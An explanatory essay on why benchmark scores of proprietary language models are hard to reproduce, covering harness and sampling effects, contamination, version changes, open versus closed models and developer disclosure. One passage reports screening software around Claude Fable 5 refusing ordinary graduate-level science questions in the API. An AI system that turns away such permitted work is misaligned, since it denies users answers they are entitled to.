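# Reproducibility and Secrecy in Evaluating Proprietary Large Language Models

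## What a capability result depends on and what companies keep secret

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models, sell access to them, and announce what they can do, often as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Another laboratory can usually check a scientific result by building the apparatus and repeating the experiment. These models, however, are commercial products whose inner workings the companies keep secret, and outside researchers often cannot rerun the tests that produced the scores.

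### Building and serving a model

A model's architecture specifies the calculations it performs, including how many layers of arithmetic it has, how they connect, and how it converts text to numbers and back. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and current models have billions of them. Together, the architecture and weights determine how the model responds. Training sets the weights. In the main training run, software feeds the model a huge body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is further training after the main run that shapes behaviour, such as how the model follows instructions or whether it reasons in steps before answering.

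Most companies describe these stages only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes them in full for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives figures that outsiders lack for ChatGPT or Claude. The larger model has 32 billion weights. It trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents. Fine-tuning had three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts. All this took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, 47 days for the main training and 9 for fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $2.75 million, excluding most of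 the research needed to develop the training method.

Once a commercial model is finished, the company keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers reach the model through a chat service or an API, the interface by which a program sends text to a hosted model and receives its reply. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what can sit between the customer and the model: system prompts (instructions the provider places before the user's text, often hidden), filters, web search, customization for the individual user and hidden reasoning steps. The core model produces only a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule then picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If the model gives one token 70% and another 30% at temperature 1, a temperature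 of 0.5 changes that to about 84% and 16%, and near zero the likelier token is picked almost every time. The paper notes that even with such controls, the commercial APIs do not offer fully deterministic output, so the same question can get different answers.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. A fully open model also includes the training data and training code.

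| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mostly secret | Public | Public |
| Weights | Secret | Public | Public |
| Training data | Secret | Usually secret | Public |
| Fine-tuning method | Secret or in outline | Often in outline | Public |
| Training code | Secret | Usually secret | Public |
| System prompt, filters, sampling | Company decides, shows little | Whoever runs the model decides | Whoever runs the model decides |

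GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are open-weight, and Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus are fully open. The difference between open-weight and fully open models affects how closely researchers can study training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes the way models use what they have learned, could compare Gemma and Qwen only before and after all of fine-tuning. It could follow Olmo and Apertus through each stage, because their developers released the weights after each one. Some open-weight releases don't allow even a before-and-after comparison. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not published a version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 from before fine-tuning.

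### What stands behind "80%"

Suppose a company announces that its model scores 80% on a test. A second team would need everything in the following table to repeat the result.

| What the second team needs | Who has it if the model is closed |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | **Company alone**; outsiders see a name or date |
| System prompt, filters and other hidden parts | **Company alone**, unless it publishes them |
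| Serving hardware and software | **Company alone** |
| Whether the questions were in the training data | **Company alone**, if it has checked |
| Wording of the prompt | Everyone, if the company reports it |
| Sampling settings | Everyone, if reported and if the API allows them |
| Number of attempts per question | Everyone, if reported |
| Tools and the software that runs them | Everyone, if released |
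| Computing budget, including time limits | Everyone, if reported; outsiders must also afford it |
| Scoring rule and the questions counted | Usually public, but companies sometimes modify them |

On a simple test, the prompt and temperature hardly matter. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the independent benchmarking group Epoch AI, reports that popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, all use different prompts and temperatures. When Epoch AI varied both on an open-weight OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. It saw swings of similar size without changing anything, and with 198 questions the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. Epoch AI also found that the GPQA Diamond scores developers announce match independent runs, so a score can be accurate even if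 outsiders can't repeat the exact procedure that produced it.

Tests of agents are more sensitive to setup. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, and the software that operates it is called a scaffold or harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Memory and processor limits also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, gained 6 percentage points on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, when engineers removed those limits, partly because fewer runs crashed and partly because the model could try methods that needed more resources. Anthropic adds that a provider can reserve hardware for its own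 tests, which outsiders cannot easily do.

A result also depends on luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Allowing more attempts also raises the score if one success is enough. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 88.0% on a test of taking apart compiled software with one attempt per task, and 99.2% within four.

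The same announcement shows how much a harness can change a reported score. OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, scored by how few moves the player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, ran the model itself and published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It reached 99.9% with a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These best scores came at different effort settings, but the gap was nearly as wide when both runs used maximum effort. Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6% with the other, at a cost of $17,332.

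ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what the test is for, and so about which of these is Astra's "real" score. ARC Prize wants one plain interface for every company's model, so that comparisons are fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that customers use the model with retained reasoning, and that a harness that discards it measures something nobody uses. Switching on the two settings had raised the score of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled, which seems right. The 99.9% score held up under an outside tester, but it depends on a reasoning record that ARC Prize could pass back to the model but could not read.

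The exact version of a model being tested can also be hard to identify. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, screening software checked each prompt first. In Anthropic's own apps, it sent flagged prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while in the API it returned a refusal. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when it let Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Either number could be reported as Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond.

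Even the scoring rule may need checking. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Companies also drop questions for practical reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

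Training data is the ingredient that outsiders can do least about. If it contains test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination, a test can end up measuring memory instead of skill. OpenAI raised this concern about ExploitBench, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on 20 flaws from the preceding three months. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not allow the required attack at all. Outsiders cannot separate the two explanations without the training data. Open weights do not help much here. Ettinger and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning experiments on open-weight models in which spurious rewards worked as well as true ones, a result they link to test questions in the undisclosed training data.

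A company could supply much of the missing information in a page of notes giving its prompt, sampling settings, number of attempts, budget and scoring rule. These details would reveal little about how it built the model. Epoch AI does this for its own tests, publishing the task definitions and stating that it uses default temperatures and an empty system prompt. OpenAI discloses some of this in its footnotes for Astra. It reports that the scores are the maximum at any effort setting and that some come from a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's, though outsiders cannot check how slight the difference is.

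### Reproducible, replicable, secret

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, gives badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproduction as "Different team, same experimental setup", which in computing means that "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own ..." (the original code, data and other materials). It defines replication as "Different team, different experimental setup", with artifacts that the second group develops "completely independently". ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences, but fields still use them in contradictory ways. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025)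 adds that rerunning a study on a commercial model fits neither definition well, because the model may have changed and the published materials are often incomplete.

Secrecy makes results on closed models harder to reproduce and to replicate. Reproducing a score requires using the company's system on the company's terms. Replicating it would mean training a comparable model from scratch without the company's training recipe, and the cost of Olmo gives some idea of how expensive that would be even for a fairly small model.

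Trade-secret law supports a company's choice to keep such details secret. Under the US Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, information is a trade secret if it is actually secret, its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. Weights, data selections and fine-tuning methods can qualify, and publishing them would end their protection. However, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, so trade-secret law does not by itself forbid outsiders from working out a method through lawful study.

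Companies did not always use that protection. Michaelov and colleagues describe early models such as Google's BERT, from 2018, as primarily scientific artifacts, and researchers could download BERT and examine it. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse and released it in stages. It published the complete weights that November, and later told the US government that it had seen no significant misuse by then. With GPT-3 the company offered only an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few others could afford to run so large a model, and a company can cut off people who abuse a service but cannot recall weights it has released. The GPT-3 paper still described the architecture and the sources of training data. Later reports omitted those as well, and the best-known case is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

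An outsider who reads that a model scored 80% has only the number, any notes the company chose to publish with it, and access to a product that may differ from the system the company tested. What can the outsider reasonably conclude from a result that nobody outside the company can repeat?

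## What can be inferred from a model that outsiders cannot inspect

Nineteenth-century psychologists faced a similar question when they tried to work out what animals understand from their behavior. Some philosophers now expect researchers to repeat those psychologists' mistakes with language models.

### Clever animals

George Romanes, a British zoologist and friend of Charles Darwin, tried to gather all the more important facts about animal minds in *Animal Intelligence* (1882). He relied heavily on other people's reports. Much of the book consists of long quotations, according to Darwin Online's page on it. One story came from the Bishop of Carlisle, who thought he had watched rooks put a jackdaw on trial. The jackdaw cawed, the rooks cawed back, and after a while they seemed to acquit it.

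The bishop may have described the birds' movements correctly, but the trial was his interpretation. Nobody could repeat the scene, and nobody had counted the times when rooks and a jackdaw made a noise together and nothing like a verdict followed.

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that observers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a simpler one would explain what it did. His fox terrier, Tony, could lift the latch of a garden gate with his head and let himself out. Morgan had watched him learn, and knew that the dog first lifted the latch by accident while poking his head through the railings, then took weeks to become quick at it. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

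The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered arithmetic questions in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof. A commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and failed when the questioner did not know it or was out of sight. His correct answers came from reacting to tiny movements that people unintentionally made when he reached the right number, not from doing arithmetic. Pfungst found this out without looking inside the horse, but he needed access to the same horse day after day and control over who asked the questions and what Hans could see.

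Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that research on language models is set to repeat problems that animal and human psychology have already faced. They write that early researchers on animal minds relied too much on anecdotes and read a great deal into behaviour that may have been a fluke. The field recovered by moving to experiments that any laboratory could repeat, on animals raised in controlled conditions. More recently, well-known textbook effects in human psychology turned out to rest on statistical artefacts or even fraud, and researchers called for everyone to publish protocols, materials and analysis plans. These reforms work only if other people can get the materials. Companies guard the training data and fine-tuning methods of the best models as trade secrets, so Millière and Buckner call many of the most alluring results "essentially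 anecdotes about systems which are unavailable to outside researchers". Their example is the 2023 "Sparks" paper, in which Microsoft researchers described striking feats by an early version of GPT-4.

An anecdote is weak evidence of how well a model does something. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of puzzle one time in 20. Someone who tries 50 such puzzles has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success. If they publish only a success, readers cannot tell this model from one that solves such puzzles every time.

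That problem comes from picking results and not counting failures, and it has little to do with secrecy. A hand-picked success is an anecdote even when the model is fully open, while testing a closed model on 500 questions fixed in advance, with every failure counted, produces more than an anecdote. Secrecy becomes a problem at the next step, when somebody wants to change one condition at a time, as Pfungst did. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that only a few invited researchers can reach. They can partly do it with a model sold through an API, since anyone can repeat a question and vary the wording. Millière and Buckner's comparison therefore fits early-access demonstrations better than it fits public products.

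Switching to open models would not solve everything. Some abilities may appear only at extreme scale, so researchers who want to understand the largest deployed systems cannot assume that findings on smaller open models will carry over. How much this matters depends partly on whether abilities appear suddenly. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, cite evidence that the scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. For example, if a task has ten steps and counts as solved only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of such tasks. At 95% per step, it solves about 60%. Other researchers reply, fairly, that all-or-nothing scores are the ones that matter in real use, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

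Open models have also improved since 2024. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and quickly make up the rest. The gap can be wider on harder tests. A comment on *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites US government tests on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which DeepSeek v4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Researchers who studied only the open model would have missed whatever led to the closed models' higher scores.

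### Versions, hidden parts and missing probabilities

Millière and Buckner cover secrecy in a few paragraphs. Michaelov and colleagues spell out which conclusions secrecy prevents researchers from drawing. They focus on research whose findings should hold beyond the day of the test, and describe three problems with drawing such conclusions from a closed model's output.

The versioning problem is that the same model name may later refer to a different system. In 2024 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November, and the default could change with each release. A paper that reports a result only for "GPT-4o" doesn't identify the version tested. Naming a snapshot, a dated version that the company says it will not change, helps with this. But outsiders have to take the company's word that the snapshot and the system around it stay the same, and researchers have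 measured large changes between versions of hosted models. Companies also withdraw old models, after which nobody can repeat the tests run on them.

Michaelov and colleagues would accept a fairly modest remedy in which providers let users choose an exact version, keep it available long enough for other researchers to make their comparisons, and give users some reason to trust that it has not changed. They know of no provider that does all this. Providers have ordinary business reasons not to, since each old version kept online is another target for attackers and another system for engineers to maintain. A result reported with its test date is still useful, like an old opinion poll, because it describes the system on that date. The date also helps readers recognize when not to rely on the result.

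The credit assignment problem is that of determining which part of a product produced an answer. If a chatbot gets long multiplications right, the model may have learned to multiply, or it may have passed the numbers to a calculator, which is known to improve a system's arithmetic. In a closed product, the two can look the same from outside. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) gives an example from psychology. When asked for a sad story in the first person, GPT tends to add a happy ending or a moral. This tendency could come from the text it trained on, from human feedback, or from safeguards the company built in. A psychologist studying what a machine can learn from language alone needs to distinguish between these sources.

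Some research can be done without inspecting the model, because its subject is the product as a whole. Eastwood reports that closed models account for about 80% of usage. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or treats women's names differently from men's, the public is exposed to that behavior whichever component causes it. Michaelov and colleagues agree that studies of how AI affects people should generally test the systems people actually use, and they compare such work to earlier studies of gender bias in Google Translate. Studies of the whole product cannot show why it behaves as it does or whether it will continue to do so.

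The third difficulty is information restriction, meaning that a closed model returns little besides text. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about Marissa, who forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be unusual but would work, while water would not. Researchers can test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is a third word. They can read both probabilities from an open-weight model, but a closed model returns only the word it picked.

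Researchers who cannot see a model's word probabilities could estimate them by sampling many answers and counting, but unlikely words require very large samples. If the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.2% and "water" 0.001%, a researcher sampling at temperature 1 would need about 500 answers on average to see "leaves" once and about 100,000 to see "water". If the provider's sampling rule discards very unlikely words, as many such rules do, neither word may ever appear. Asking the model directly which word makes more sense takes fewer queries, but it tests whether the model can answer questions about sentences, which is a different skill. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at this skill, so the substitute test may overstate the ability of closed models in particular.

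The same gap affects practical questions, such as how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis. Most methods of estimating confidence use the model's word probabilities. The model can write "90% sure", but nothing guarantees that this matches the probabilities used to pick its words. Some APIs return probabilities for the text the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that returns them for words the researcher chooses, except those for GPT-3 and another early model, both now withdrawn.

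Text output also doesn't show the steps between question and answer. Millière and Buckner use Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, to illustrate what researchers can do when they can see inside a model. Although the model was never shown a board, researchers could read the state of the board from the numbers inside the model as it ran. When they altered those numbers so that an empty square registered as one of the current player's pieces, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Such evidence distinguishes a model that tracks the game from one that repeats familiar sequences of moves. Millière and Buckner found that it was sorely lacking for the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, partly because only the companies had the weights. Demand for this access is considerable. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report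 from a Georgetown University research centre, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights.

Michaelov and colleagues sum up their analysis in a table, which reads as follows with their terms put into plainer words.

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
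| Show that some system can do a thing (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only in principle, if versions are stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versions are stable and hidden parts are known | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are dealt with | Yes |
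| Explain behaviour from the model's internals | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The third row is stricter than many purposes require. The agreement between Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores and the developers' own is evidence that the measured rate was stable enough for that test, regardless of what the companies promised. Similar agreement would be weaker evidence for an agent working through hundreds of steps, where small differences can build up. An open-weight model makes a stable measurement possible, but the researcher still has to choose sensible questions and, if memorization is a concern, find out what was in the training data.

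### What a single success shows

Even writers who think closed models are unsuitable for most research accept the inferences in the first two rows. If a secret model writes a correct proof, a proof checker can verify it without any information about the model. One documented success also refutes the claim that no machine can do a particular task. This holds even if the company has since changed the model or the success came on the fortieth attempt.

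Ong points out that a model's success can serve as an existence proof that certain conditions are sufficient for an ability, but its failure does not show that something it lacks is necessary, because a better model may later succeed without it. Researchers once took failures on the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, as a sign that learning from word statistics could not be enough. Ong warns that this conclusion never followed logically and that a single, more capable model would be enough to overturn it.

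Psychologists who use language models as existence proofs usually want to show that an ability can arise from exposure to text alone, with no inborn grammar and no body. Ong notes that this reasoning relies on knowing, at least roughly, what the model encountered in training. Outsiders cannot be sure what went into a closed product, because the company may have added images, specially written exercises or a calculator. The model's success still shows that a machine can do the task, but not what a machine needs in order to learn it.

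### Whether papers must compare themselves with closed models

Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, took a stricter position in her post *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, published in April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare a new method with, and reviewers often reject papers that omit one they consider essential. Rogers proposed this rule for reviewers: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

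Rogers sets a high bar for "open" models. People must be able to download the model, run it offline and pass it on after the original provider withdraws it, and its developers must document the training data for each version. Most open-weight models would fail the documentation requirement. A model is "reasonably reproducible" if its developers published enough for someone with the right computers, possibly a supercomputer, to build it again. Rogers and Luccioni later asked for less. They recommended the most transparent models available, and their suggestions included Meta's LLaMA, whose weights researchers could get.

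To illustrate Rogers's reasoning, suppose a university team invents a translation method that scores 70 on a test where the best open system scores 65 and a commercial one scores 75. To learn anything about their method from the 75, the team would have to know that the commercial system doesn't already use the same idea, that its lead comes from a better method rather than more data, a larger model or a lucky training run, and that it was not trained on the test data. They know none of this, so they can conclude only that some unspecified combination of methods and data can reach 75. Rogers accepts the commercial score as an existence proof or an upper bound, and advises such a team to claim an improvement over the best open system.

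An upper bound is a sort of comparison, however. Readers of the team's paper would probably like to know that they can already buy something better, and leaving the number out could make the new method look more useful than it is. Michaelov and colleagues allow closed models as an "upper baseline (however unstable)" for this reason. Rogers's rule also allows this, since it only limits what reviewers may demand and authors can still report a score. She also concedes that prompting a closed model may be good enough if the aim is just to get something working. She objects to treating a product's score as a measurement of a method.

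Rogers is less persuasive when she argues from a model's behaviour. ChatGPT had become known for a comic set of instructions, in the style of the King James Bible, for removing a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. She and her colleagues tried the prompt, typed "CVR" by accident, and got generic advice about cleaning a sticky substance off an electrical device. Correcting the typo did not change the advice. Rogers takes this to suggest that the original answer was less impressive than it looked. She may be right, but her evidence is one conversation with a system that no longer exists, which is anecdotal by the standard she applies to others. Her underlying point does not depend on this test. Even a made-up question has parts that resemble the training data, and nobody can tell how closely without seeing that data.

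The reviewing rules of her field now include a milder version of her proposal. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences, gives reviewers a list of common but weak criticisms, one of which is that the authors should have compared their work with a closed model. The guidelines call such a request "only reasonable if it directly bears on the claim the authors are making". They mention possible test contamination and the lack of information about closed models, and add that many important questions need more openness than many of today's best models offer.

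This policy seems about right, because it makes the need for a closed model depend on the claim. A team that says its translator beats every product on the market has to test those products. But to show that a change to the training method improves translation, a team needs two models that differ only in that change, which closed products cannot provide. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy of this kind, and they want to go further. They would require authors to justify every general claim that rests on a closed model, and would let reviewers reject papers that don't.

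None of these critics opposes research on closed models. Rogers calls independent analysis of commercial systems strictly necessary, and Rogers and Luccioni list audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as useful work. But Rogers worries that critics end up as unpaid quality control, because when they publish examples of biased answers, the company can patch those answers without fixing the cause. She suggests work whose findings are harder to patch away, such as studies of whether people check what a chatbot tells them or whether it works equally well for different groups.

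### False, unproved or narrower

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 80% on a test of 500 questions. The narrowest claim is that a particular system gave 400 correct answers on a particular day. If the company publishes the answers, anyone can mark them without access to the weights. A broader claim is that the system gets about 80% of such questions right. Outsiders can test this if the company sells access to the same system, preferably with new questions that it cannot have memorized. The claim that customers will get 80% next month depends on the company not changing the system.

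A claim that one model is better than a rival's may be about the products or about how they were built. Outsiders can test the products, just as a magazine can test two cars without seeing the engine designs. They cannot check claims about training methods or architectures, or an explanation of a result, such as the claim that a score rose because a new kind of training taught the model to reason. Clever Hans is a warning about such explanations. The commission was right that nobody was cheating, but people who concluded that the horse could do arithmetic were wrong.

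These arguments do not show that any of the claims is false. A failed replication in psychology is evidence against an effect because a second team has run the experiment and not found it, but there is no such evidence either way when the second team cannot run the experiment at all. It is more accurate to call the broader claims unproved to outsiders. The company's staff can hold the version fixed, switch off the filters and look at the weights, so they may have established the explanation thoroughly. Everyone else has to rely on reports from a company that is selling the model.

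Secrecy also weakens claims about what a model cannot do. Millière and Buckner point out that people who know a subject still make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and that a model's errors may likewise not show that it lacks an ability. A closed product can also fail for other reasons, such as a filter or a badly chosen system prompt. Claude Fable 5's low GPQA Diamond score when refusals were counted as failures reflected Anthropic's screening software much more than the model's knowledge of science. Sceptics who cite a closed model's errors therefore face the same problems as enthusiasts who cite its successes, and Ong's asymmetry makes the sceptics' position the weaker of the two.

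Companies could let outsiders test more of these claims without releasing the weights. They could keep snapshots available for a few years, offer the model without the surrounding tools and filters, and return probabilities for words the researcher picks. The original GPT-3 service came close, since it gave customers the bare model and those probabilities. However, detailed outputs also help the seller's competitors train cheaper copies.

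## What developers disclose and what the law lets them withhold

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4 when it announced the model on 14 March 2023, citing competition and safety. Other developers now give similar reasons for withholding information, and legislators in Europe and California have tried to make them disclose more.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages but describes the model in only a few lines. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the type of architecture that nearly all language models use. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it using people's ratings of its answers. Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation used in training, the data or the training method.

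The GPT-4 Technical Report gives far more detail about results than about how the model was built. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also checked the training data for exam questions, which outsiders could not do. Where it found some, it scored the exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, had got into the training data by mistake, and it left that benchmark out of the reported results.

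OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) is even harder to check. The company's engineers trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c to their losses, where C is the compute, L is the loss, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute they added. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, using models that had at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and it came very close to the final loss. Readers can see that the points lie on the curve, but they cannot repeat the prediction, because the published chart shows each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and the test text was OpenAI's private code.

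On the day of GPT-4's release, Ben Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, drew attention to the paragraph about what OpenAI was withholding. Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, argued that the choice of training data shapes a model's biases, so people need to know about the data to decide where not to use the model. He cited GPT-2, for which OpenAI had picked web pages by their upvotes on Reddit. When Nomic mapped a public recreation of that collection, awful material was easy to find. Schmidt could make this criticism only because OpenAI had described how it chose the pages, and it released no similar description for GPT-4.

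William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that a company has every right to keep its product secret, but that OpenAI was "masquerading as research". A benchmark score in an academic paper usually comes with code and data that let readers check it, and he saw no way to validate GPT-4's scores. That somewhat overstates the problem, because OpenAI released Evals, its software for running benchmarks, and stated how many worked examples its benchmark prompts contained, so anyone with access to GPT-4 could run similar tests. Falcon had a stronger point about explaining the scores. GPT-4 might have improved because of a new fine-tuning technique or better data, and readers could not tell which.

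OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret mainly for commercial reasons, by the account of Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time. He defended the decision in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an article in The Verge, saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build and that many others wanted to do the same. He called safety a less salient reason than competition, but expected that to change as models became able to cause more harm. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." In a clip that Stanford eCorner included the following month in *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that current models were not that capable, although OpenAI was already closed.

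The company later softened its position, at least in words. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled the industry with a strong open-weight model, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI later released open-weight models, but it disclosed less about its flagship model that year.

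### Scoring companies on disclosure

The evidence for that decline comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the December 2025 edition, which still appears to be the latest.

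The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, with no partial credit. Of these, 34 cover how the company built the model, including its data, compute and costs. Another 30 cover the model itself and the company's tests of it, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and which uses the company forbids.

Companies that agree to take part have about four weeks to write a report answering every indicator for their flagship model. When an important company declines, the researchers write the report themselves from public documents. Two researchers score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then see their scores and can contest them or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly 10 points that year.

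Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's five largest sources of licensed data as "Not disclosed". The entry scores zero, even though the notes to the question mention the Associated Press as a reported source. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry is a standard sentence about protecting proprietary information. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave a specific reason.

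| Company and model | Score in 2025 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | Public |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | Secret |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Public |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | Secret |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Secret |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | Secret |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | Secret |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | Public |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | Public |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | Public |
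| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | Secret |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | Secret |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | Secret |

(Wan and colleagues also print 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in places, but only the scores in the table fit their average.)

A company can score high on the index even if outsiders cannot repeat its results. Writer's Palmyra X5 is a closed model, yet it scores almost three times as high as Qwen 3, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The index is meant to cover more than reproducibility, so it gives a point for disclosing water use or a whistleblower policy, just as it does for publishing test code.

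The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025, but the three editions are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to write reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The 2025 edition kept only 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 and revised the other 36, often to make them harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for after the main training run. The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to about 49,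 much less than the overall average did. IBM and Writer improved a great deal, while Meta, Mistral and OpenAI fell sharply.

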